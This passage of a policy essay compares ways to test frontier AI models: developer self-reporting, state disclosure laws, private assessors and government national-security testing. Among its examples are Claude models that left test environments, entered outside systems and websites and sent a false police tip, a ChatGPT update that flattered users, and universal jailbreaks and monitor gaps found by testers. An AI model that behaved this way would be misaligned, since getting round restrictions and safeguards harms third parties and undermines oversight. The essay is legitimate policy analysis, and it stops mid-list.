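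Companies can change their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026. TIME reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* that the company was giving up its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone wouldn't help if others carried on. That argument is reasonable, but it's also a good reason not to rely on a single company's promise. Competition puts pressure on every developer to loosen its threshold, even developers that would prefer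 a stricter one.

Developers have also sometimes published system cards late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a kind of system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A late card may describe good tests, but people outside the company can't object to them before customers have the model.

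Deadlines are probably the most serious problem. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, down from months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true, but automation mostly speeds up tests that someone has already thought of.

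Two weeks later OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for flattery. In-house testing had produced the right warning and managers overrode it, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days, faster than any government could have ordered it to.

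A more serious case emerged on the day of the White House accord. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The newspaper had seen company emails, and according to Duball's account of them, executives wanted faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If this is accurate, people at the company understood the danger, but their expertise wasn't enough because they didn't control the schedule.

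### Claude's actions on real websites

The disclosures of 2026 are the best evidence both for and against relying on developers to report on themselves. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Meta had by early August become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Mascellino notes that by September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

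On October 9, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and ordinary work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including those of US government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

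Anthropic found these cases itself and published them, including the embarrassing ones. An outside tester would have struggled to find them, because the evidence was in the company's own logs. In July, for example, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so the police had little reason to trace it to an AI company.

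But Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times in *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026). A company with complete logs can still fail to read them promptly. Outsiders also can't tell from the incidents a company discloses how many others it missed or kept to itself. They would need at least a sample of the logs to estimate that.

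### What state laws make developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes part of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that, under the approach behind the law, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say.

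The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes.

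SB 53 doesn't say what the threshold should be or which tests to run, and a company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. But a company can now be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking a published promise or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. That is a small amount for these companies. In the earlier invented example, skipping tests saved $2 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter even a company that was certain to get caught.

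SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines wouldn't have sped up the detection of the Philadelphia tip, because they run from discovery. The tip almost certainly wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, since the definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

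New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar disclosure rules but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive the reports and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law. Ziosi says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, the "verify" half of the approach. Until it does, officials will mostly be checking companies' documents against other documents from the same companies.

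### The Boeing comparison

Critics of self-policing often point to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane but delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

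*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a House of Representatives committee, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported feeling potential undue pressure. As with OpenAI's reported emails, the company had the relevant expertise, but the warning didn't reach anyone who would act on it.

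The comparison with Boeing fails in several ways, only some of which favor leaving testing to the developers. Boeing had to meet standards written by the FAA and couldn't sell the plane without the agency's certificate. An American AI developer needs no certificate, so it has more freedom than Boeing ever had. But the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and could have checked MCAS properly if Boeing had been open about it. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, which strengthens the argument for relying on the people who build them. Aviation's record also suggests that delegation can work, since commercial flying became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating much of its certification work.

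Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in 2020 it gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it and made it illegal for managers to unduly pressure those employees. In-house AI testers have less protection. SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against risk-assessment staff who report a catastrophic danger, but it gives those staff no authority over a release.

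## The case for independent private assessors

Boeing could pressure the people who certified its planes because it employed them. An AI developer's managers are less able to pressure an outside assessor, who has a different employer. Supporters of private assessment want these assessors to do most of the testing, rather than the developer or a security agency.

Many supporters of private assessors distrust politicians as well as companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The Federation of American Scientists says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and expertise. One of these, *Loper Bright* (2024), ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Federation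 proposes that private experts judge the models while agencies oversee the experts.

According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. The White House accord also asks each company to use an external auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments.

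### Three designs

Three American proposals from 2026 answer it differently.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who oversees the assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Developers that opt in to an industry fee | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, a federal body |
| Federally funded research centers | The federal government | The Defense Department | The sponsoring agency |
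| Licensed verification organisations | Probably the developer, as the client | The developer, from those with a license | The US center |

The Federation of American Scientists proposed the clearinghouse in September. It would accredit assessors who met minimum standards and then assign them to developers, so an assessor couldn't win work by promising leniency. But because the fee is opt-in, a developer that expected a bad result could presumably stay out. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it would face some of the political pressure the proposal is meant to avoid. However, an official who wanted a lenient result would have to influence the choice of assessor, which is harder than editing a report.

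In October the Federation of American Scientists made a narrower proposal for the NSA's classified cyber test. The Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as an outside check. These centers work for the government under long-term contracts that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

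These centers would be independent of developers but not of the security agencies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centers and already pays them. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praises such centers for giving objective analysis while staying aligned with government priorities. Those two qualities could conflict if a center thought the NSA's test was badly designed. The centers would probably catch technical mistakes, but they seem less likely to tell their sponsor that it was testing for the wrong dangers.

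The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill published in June, would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Twice a year, the verifier would judge whether the developer had done enough about catastrophic risks for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them. A private firm would therefore decide how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product, which is at least partly a political question.

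Fathom, which says it developed the verification approach, describes it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* as a crash test of the products themselves. Under the draft bill, however, much of the work would be judging how a developer operates. Verifiers would review its safety framework, its monitoring, and its fixes for known problems. They would probably test models too, since applicants for a license must say which benchmarks they would use.

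In July, the bill's sponsors introduced a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The revised bill would require a licensed verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The bill would also make developers publish verifiers' reports, with redactions, and have Congress's auditors report each year on how independent the verifiers are.

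### Which tests to hand over

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) offers a rule for dividing auditing between governments and private firms. It examines nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes were high and a few large firms dominated the industry, while private auditors did more where there was a lot of routine work.

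Their rule has three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the information is sensitive, or checking the developer's claims is expensive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that the public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of audits favors private firms, provided that they don't need sensitive information.
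3. Match the auditor to the answers.

A public body should be directly involved in testing whether a model without safeguards could help someone make a nerve agent, because the possible harm is enormous, the results are sensitive, and no standard procedure exists. Private firms under public oversight can check whether a company follows its own safety policy, which mostly means reading documents and interviewing staff, as auditors in other industries already do. They can also run what Stein and colleagues call black-box tests, in which the tester sees only what goes into a model and what comes out.

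Verifiers that the developer chooses fit the rule least well. Stein and colleagues would accept an auditor the company picks only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised, and neither is true of catastrophic risks from AI. The clearinghouse fits better because a public body appoints the assessor. Under this rule, the draft bill's verifiers are a reasonable choice for inspecting a company's procedures but a poor one for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

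Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded who does the auditing in each industry but didn't measure how well it works. This limit matters because they class aviation as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage, yet the FAA missed the fault in the 737 MAX.

### What deep access can yield

The best recent example of what private assessors can do comes from METR, the evaluation group that surveyed companies' safety policies. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch AI agents working inside the company. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

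Those gaps were in OpenAI's own systems, so nobody could have found them by testing a released model. A strict reading of the rule would have given this work to a public body, because it was sensitive and unstandardised. But a private group did it well, because it had the skills and OpenAI gave it access to those systems.

But OpenAI could have refused, and it may refuse next time. In September 2026 the heads of several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. An evaluator could still spend months in a company's offices and see only what the company wanted to show. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure such access produces useful results.

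In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations say that evaluators should have full control over what they write and be open about their methods and the access they got. They also say that companies should bring in several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. With a single evaluator, the public would have no way to tell whether a report was careful or went easy on the company.

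### Scale AI and Meta

The forum also says that a frontier AI company shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds.

Scale AI, which built the DualChem chemistry test with the US center, would struggle to meet these conditions. In June 2025 Meta, a frontier developer, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale also sells training data to AI developers, so it would have a conflict of interest even if Meta sold its shares.

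There is no evidence that any of this affected DualChem. Writing a test is also less sensitive than using it to judge a company, and Stein and colleagues expect that every kind of auditor, including developers, might help to write tests. But Scale AI also ran the test and kept the questions secret, so outsiders can't check whether they favor anyone. The US center could easily fix this by reviewing the questions and rerunning the test itself. Scale has argued that the US government needs a permanent, independent ability to run evaluations, which would make this kind of check possible.

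The case also shows why the wording of a conflict-of-interest rule matters. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor for its yearly audits if either has a financial interest in the other. Scale therefore couldn't audit Meta, but this clause wouldn't stop it from auditing OpenAI, even though Meta might profit if OpenAI did badly. Licensed verifiers would face a stricter requirement to show that they were independent of the whole AI industry. That protects better against bias, but it also excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models.

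### Paying the assessor

Even an assessor with no shareholders in the industry wants to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act forbids tying an auditor's fee to the result of a yearly audit, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

Good evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Stein and colleagues cite (Esther Duflo and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the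 factories they audited cut pollution.

This is close to the clearinghouse design, and it's a good reason to prefer that design to letting developers choose their assessors. It might work less well for AI, because a lenient assessor would be harder to catch. Someone can check an emissions reading by measuring the chimney again, but two competent assessors may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it's still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

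A common fund for assessments would not require an act of Congress. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would also define which assessors count as independent, based partly on their records and security practices. Developers would still have to agree to contribute, and they could stop if they disliked the results.

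The draft Great American AI Act relies more on the verifier's fear of losing its license, which the US center would have to revoke if models the verifier had approved proved insufficiently safe. That threat is serious, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go years without being found out. The draft also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the shield removes another reason to be careful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. One example would be a system that let developers rely on certificates from verifiers largely shielded from such lawsuits.

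### State secrets and ignored findings

Private assessors usually can't see the classified information that some weapons tests depend on. Federally funded research centers don't have this problem, because they already do classified work for the government.

Much important testing doesn't require state secrets, though. An assessor doesn't need intelligence files to examine whether a model cheats, a company's monitoring works, or staff follow the safety policy. METR, for example, needed cooperation from OpenAI but not from the NSA. The need for security clearance is a good reason to keep some weapons and cyber tests in government, but a weak reason to exclude private assessors from other tests.

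It's harder to make anyone act on what assessors find. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, or report back on its findings. The developer would also have to describe what it had done about the verifier's recommendations, "if any". The draft lists no fine for rejecting the advice, although later regulations could require fixes in some circumstances. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring verifiers to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model.

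Without a law, pressure for audits would have to come from the market. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that businesses might demand audits before buying AI models, and that insurers might require them before covering companies that use or build AI. This could work well for ordinary failures, such as a model that leaks customers' data. It's less promising for catastrophes, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy's limit and it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that.

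## The case for testing national-security risks only

Some people want governments to test almost only for the catastrophes that insurers have little reason to worry about. They think a public tester should find out whether a model could help someone shut down a power grid or make a nerve agent, and should leave bias and bad advice to developers, customers and other regulators. The Trump administration holds this view most firmly, and Britain has adopted a milder version.

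### Reasons for a narrow remit

Some national-security tests depend on state secrets that private assessors can't see. The argument is that a government team with few staff should spend its time on those tests, since others can test a chatbot for racial bias about as well. This is probably the best reason for testing only national-security risks, but it shows only which tests should come first, not that the government shouldn't run other tests once there is money for them.

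Supporters also argue that these dangers are severe and that testers can measure them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" on which the US center should focus. Nearly everyone agrees that a model shouldn't help make a nerve agent, but people disagree about what counts as a biased answer. Severity is a better argument than measurability, because some ordinary harms are easy to measure and some catastrophic ones aren't. NIST has measured bias in face recognition, while Anthropic's weapons trial left the company unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold.

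A full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could also help a real attacker. Security agencies are used to keeping such details secret. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to hide prompts and test questions, but a weaker one for hiding scores. Scale AI, for example, published models' results on DualChem without releasing the questions.

Limiting tests to national-security risks also keeps testers away from political speech. If officials graded how chatbots answer questions about race or elections, developers would have a reason to make the answers please whoever was in power. They would have fewer opportunities to do that in tests of hacking and chemistry. The Trump administration hasn't followed this principle consistently, though. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the administration's AI plan of July 2025 also sought to combat perceived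 ideological bias in AI, partly through government purchasing rules.

Testing fewer things takes less time, which matters when companies take part voluntarily. A developer is more likely to hand over its model for a quick test with a clear purpose than for an open-ended inquiry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI czar, defended a short federal review because, he said, "every day counts" in the AI race, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

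### How the framing took hold

The focus on security predates Trump's return to office. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI (White House, 2024) that divided voluntary testing among several agencies. The US AI Safety Institute would run unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act harmfully on their own. The NSA would run classified cyber tests, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear risks. Other agencies had to send the institute their results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. National security was the main purpose of testing but not the only one, since Biden also wanted the unclassified tests to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

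Britain moved next, on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) explained the change more fully ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that Britain couldn't enjoy AI's benefits without reducing its risks. Other government programmes, he said, would deal with bias.

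Kyle insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If so, the renaming mostly changed how the work was presented. Kyle also used "security" broadly, to include fraud and child sexual abuse images, which a new criminal misuse team would study with the Home Office. His letter added that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, which left room for work such as the institute's later tests for cheating by models.

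The American renaming was more combative. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd complaint about an institute that had no regulatory powers and tested unreleased models only with their developers' consent. Lutnick kept national security as the renamed center's main reason for testing, so he seems to have objected to how far officials had stretched the term. The center would also compare American AI with that of rival countries and check foreign systems for backdoors. Lutnick also asked it to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an awkward role for a body that tests those companies' products.

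The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gave another reason for testing. American companies lead in AI, so foreign adversaries will probably soon have models with the same dangers, and testing American models shows the government what it will have to defend against. This would be true even if developers tested their own models perfectly, so the argument appeals to people who see no need for a check on companies. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, singled out the section on these evaluations as promising, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

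The narrow remit has proved politically durable. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, yet his administration kept testing for weapons and cyber risks. A program mainly about discrimination might well have been cancelled too. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish the testing body in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

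### Nuclear secrets and Claude

Tests by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, are the clearest example of the government using knowledge that a company lacks. In April 2024 the NNSA began testing whether people could misuse Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to do things such as develop a nuclear weapon. It later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

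American law keeps most information about designing nuclear weapons secret. Anthropic's staff therefore couldn't reliably tell whether Claude's answer to a question about bomb design was right. An NNSA expert could tell, but might reveal a secret just by saying whether the answer was right.

According to Anthropic, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon rather than about nuclear power, medicine or policy, leaving out anything too secret for Anthropic to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. To check it without handing over customers' conversations, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the NNSA. The NNSA compared the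 classifier's scores with the correct labels, and Anthropic used the feedback to improve the classifier.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas very few are in real use. The test included too few harmless prompts to rule out a small rate of false alarms, and across millions of ordinary conversations even a small rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

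The classifier flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. A further review of several flagged conversations together correctly cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

This is good evidence that a state can improve a company's safeguards by sharing what it knows, but weaker evidence that a state can act as a check on the company. Anthropic decided what to do with the list, and Firstpost reported while the tests were under way that the company hadn't disclosed any findings. Without those findings, the public can't tell how dangerous the models were.

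The probing also took a year, far longer than a release schedule allows. Biden's memorandum told the Energy Department to prepare to complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, including tests of versions modified to perform better.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because governments control most of the important knowledge. Much of the relevant biology is in published papers, and many skilled hackers work for private companies, so the argument from state secrets is weaker for biological and cyber risks.

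### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump nevertheless put an intelligence agency in the lead on cyberattacks. Section 3 of the June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. NIST, the US center's parent agency, therefore had only an advisory role.

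Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it normally can on a federal standard.

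Clause (b) is voluntary for developers. They can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The aim is partly to protect critical infrastructure, since a bank or power company with early access could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the partners, because the order contains none.

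The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If the partners then had the model for two weeks, the government could have seen it 44 days before the public did. The order doesn't specify which tests officials should run or what should happen if the results are alarming. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, and that storing sensitive details about many models together on federal systems could attract attackers.

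Clause (c) rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but it applies only to that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used separate export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic shut them down entirely because it saw no other way to comply. Companies that know the government has such powers may not feel entirely free to refuse a request for early access. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary systems with broad participation tend to become expectations. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was already calling the still unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system.

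### From 90 days to 30

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May 2026 but called off the signing. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked draft, which was nearly identical to the order he signed on 2 June. The draft was already voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The main difference was that, under the draft, developers would have given the government access for up to 90 days.

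Gizmodo cites reports that Sacks had spoken to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating and that a federal review could slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary system would someday become mandatory. Trump told reporters the next morning that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead. Other reports attributed the reversal to the absence of top chief executives from the planned ceremony, while Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes it to industry complaints about overregulation.

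According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. AI companies had complained that 90 days was too burdensome, but executives at several of the largest told officials that their models were becoming more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. The companies had wanted 14 days, so 30 was a compromise, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

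On the UK institute's schedule, 90 days would leave time for all three tiers of tests, while 30 might not, so the cut mostly sacrificed the slowest and most realistic tests. But the companies' concern was also reasonable, because they often release new models every few months, and a three-month wait could use up much of a model's commercial life.

Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. He said the government would review only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". By August a senior NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The two positions may be closer than they sound, since testers can't know which models cross a threshold without examining some that don't. Still, limiting tests to national-security risks evidently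 doesn't guarantee a small program.

### One official, two jobs

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it, because no outside expert would catch mistakes. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. It says the director makes "such a determination", which could mean either task or both. The Federation reads it as both.

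The best reply is that the director doesn't work alone and has little power over developers. Three departments build the benchmark together, and the director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If the director wrongly decides that a model qualifies, its developer only receives a request for early access, which it can refuse.

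This is a good answer to developers who fear unfair treatment, but it does little to reassure people who fear that the NSA will miss something. Everyone the director must consult works for the same president, and none of them has a veto. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model won't qualify and the government may never ask for it. Because the criteria are classified, outsiders would struggle to notice the mistake.

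The NSA also has an interest in using these models itself. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants a company's best model for its own work may be reluctant to upset the company.

The Federation concedes that its proposed outside assessors would take time and money. They could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark and the threshold before any model arrives, since that work would use none of the 30 days.

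## Whether government testers find what companies miss

Government testers have repeatedly found flaws that companies missed, mostly in safeguards. When they measure what a model can do, they usually reach much the same conclusion as the developer. The NSA's cyber benchmark is classified, so almost all the public evidence comes from the UK institute, the US center and the companies' own system cards.

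The most useful cases are those where a company and a government tested the same model at about the same time. There are only a few, and even in those the testers mostly used different tasks.

### The joint tests of 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, after the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as they were then called, had both tested it. Four weeks later, the institutes published a technical report on their tests of the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) points out that the teams ran "separate but complementary tests", so neither checked the other's results.

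Anthropic had already tested its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and autonomy risks. The clearest addition from the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) was about safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) reports that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most of the American team's tests. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, describes "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. But Anthropic could easily have tried public jailbreaks itself, so the safeguard finding probably confirmed a known weakness.

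In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI reported on their tests of a version of OpenAI's o1. They assessed its capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. They didn't test its safeguards, so this exercise couldn't have found the kind of safeguard flaws that government testers later became known for finding.

### Ways past the safeguards

Better evidence came in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that the British and American teams had found in their products.

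OpenAI wrote that the US center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic described several ways that government testers got past the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

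Both companies had tested these products themselves and missed the flaws. OpenAI's quick fix suggests that nobody at the company disputed the finding.

Another useful example is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. In its system card, OpenAI reports that the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but it sent the institute a wrongly configured version, so the testers couldn't confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified.

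GPT-5.6 offers the closest thing to a head-to-head comparison, because several teams attacked the same safeguards in the weeks before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three efforts:

- OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 chip-hours of computing. With the best one it found, an attacker could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83% when nothing was blocking the model. After OpenAI's fixes, that jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.
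- Four private teams tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI fixed everything they reported before launch.
- The UK institute tested over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every one, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks, apparently without making it any less capable.

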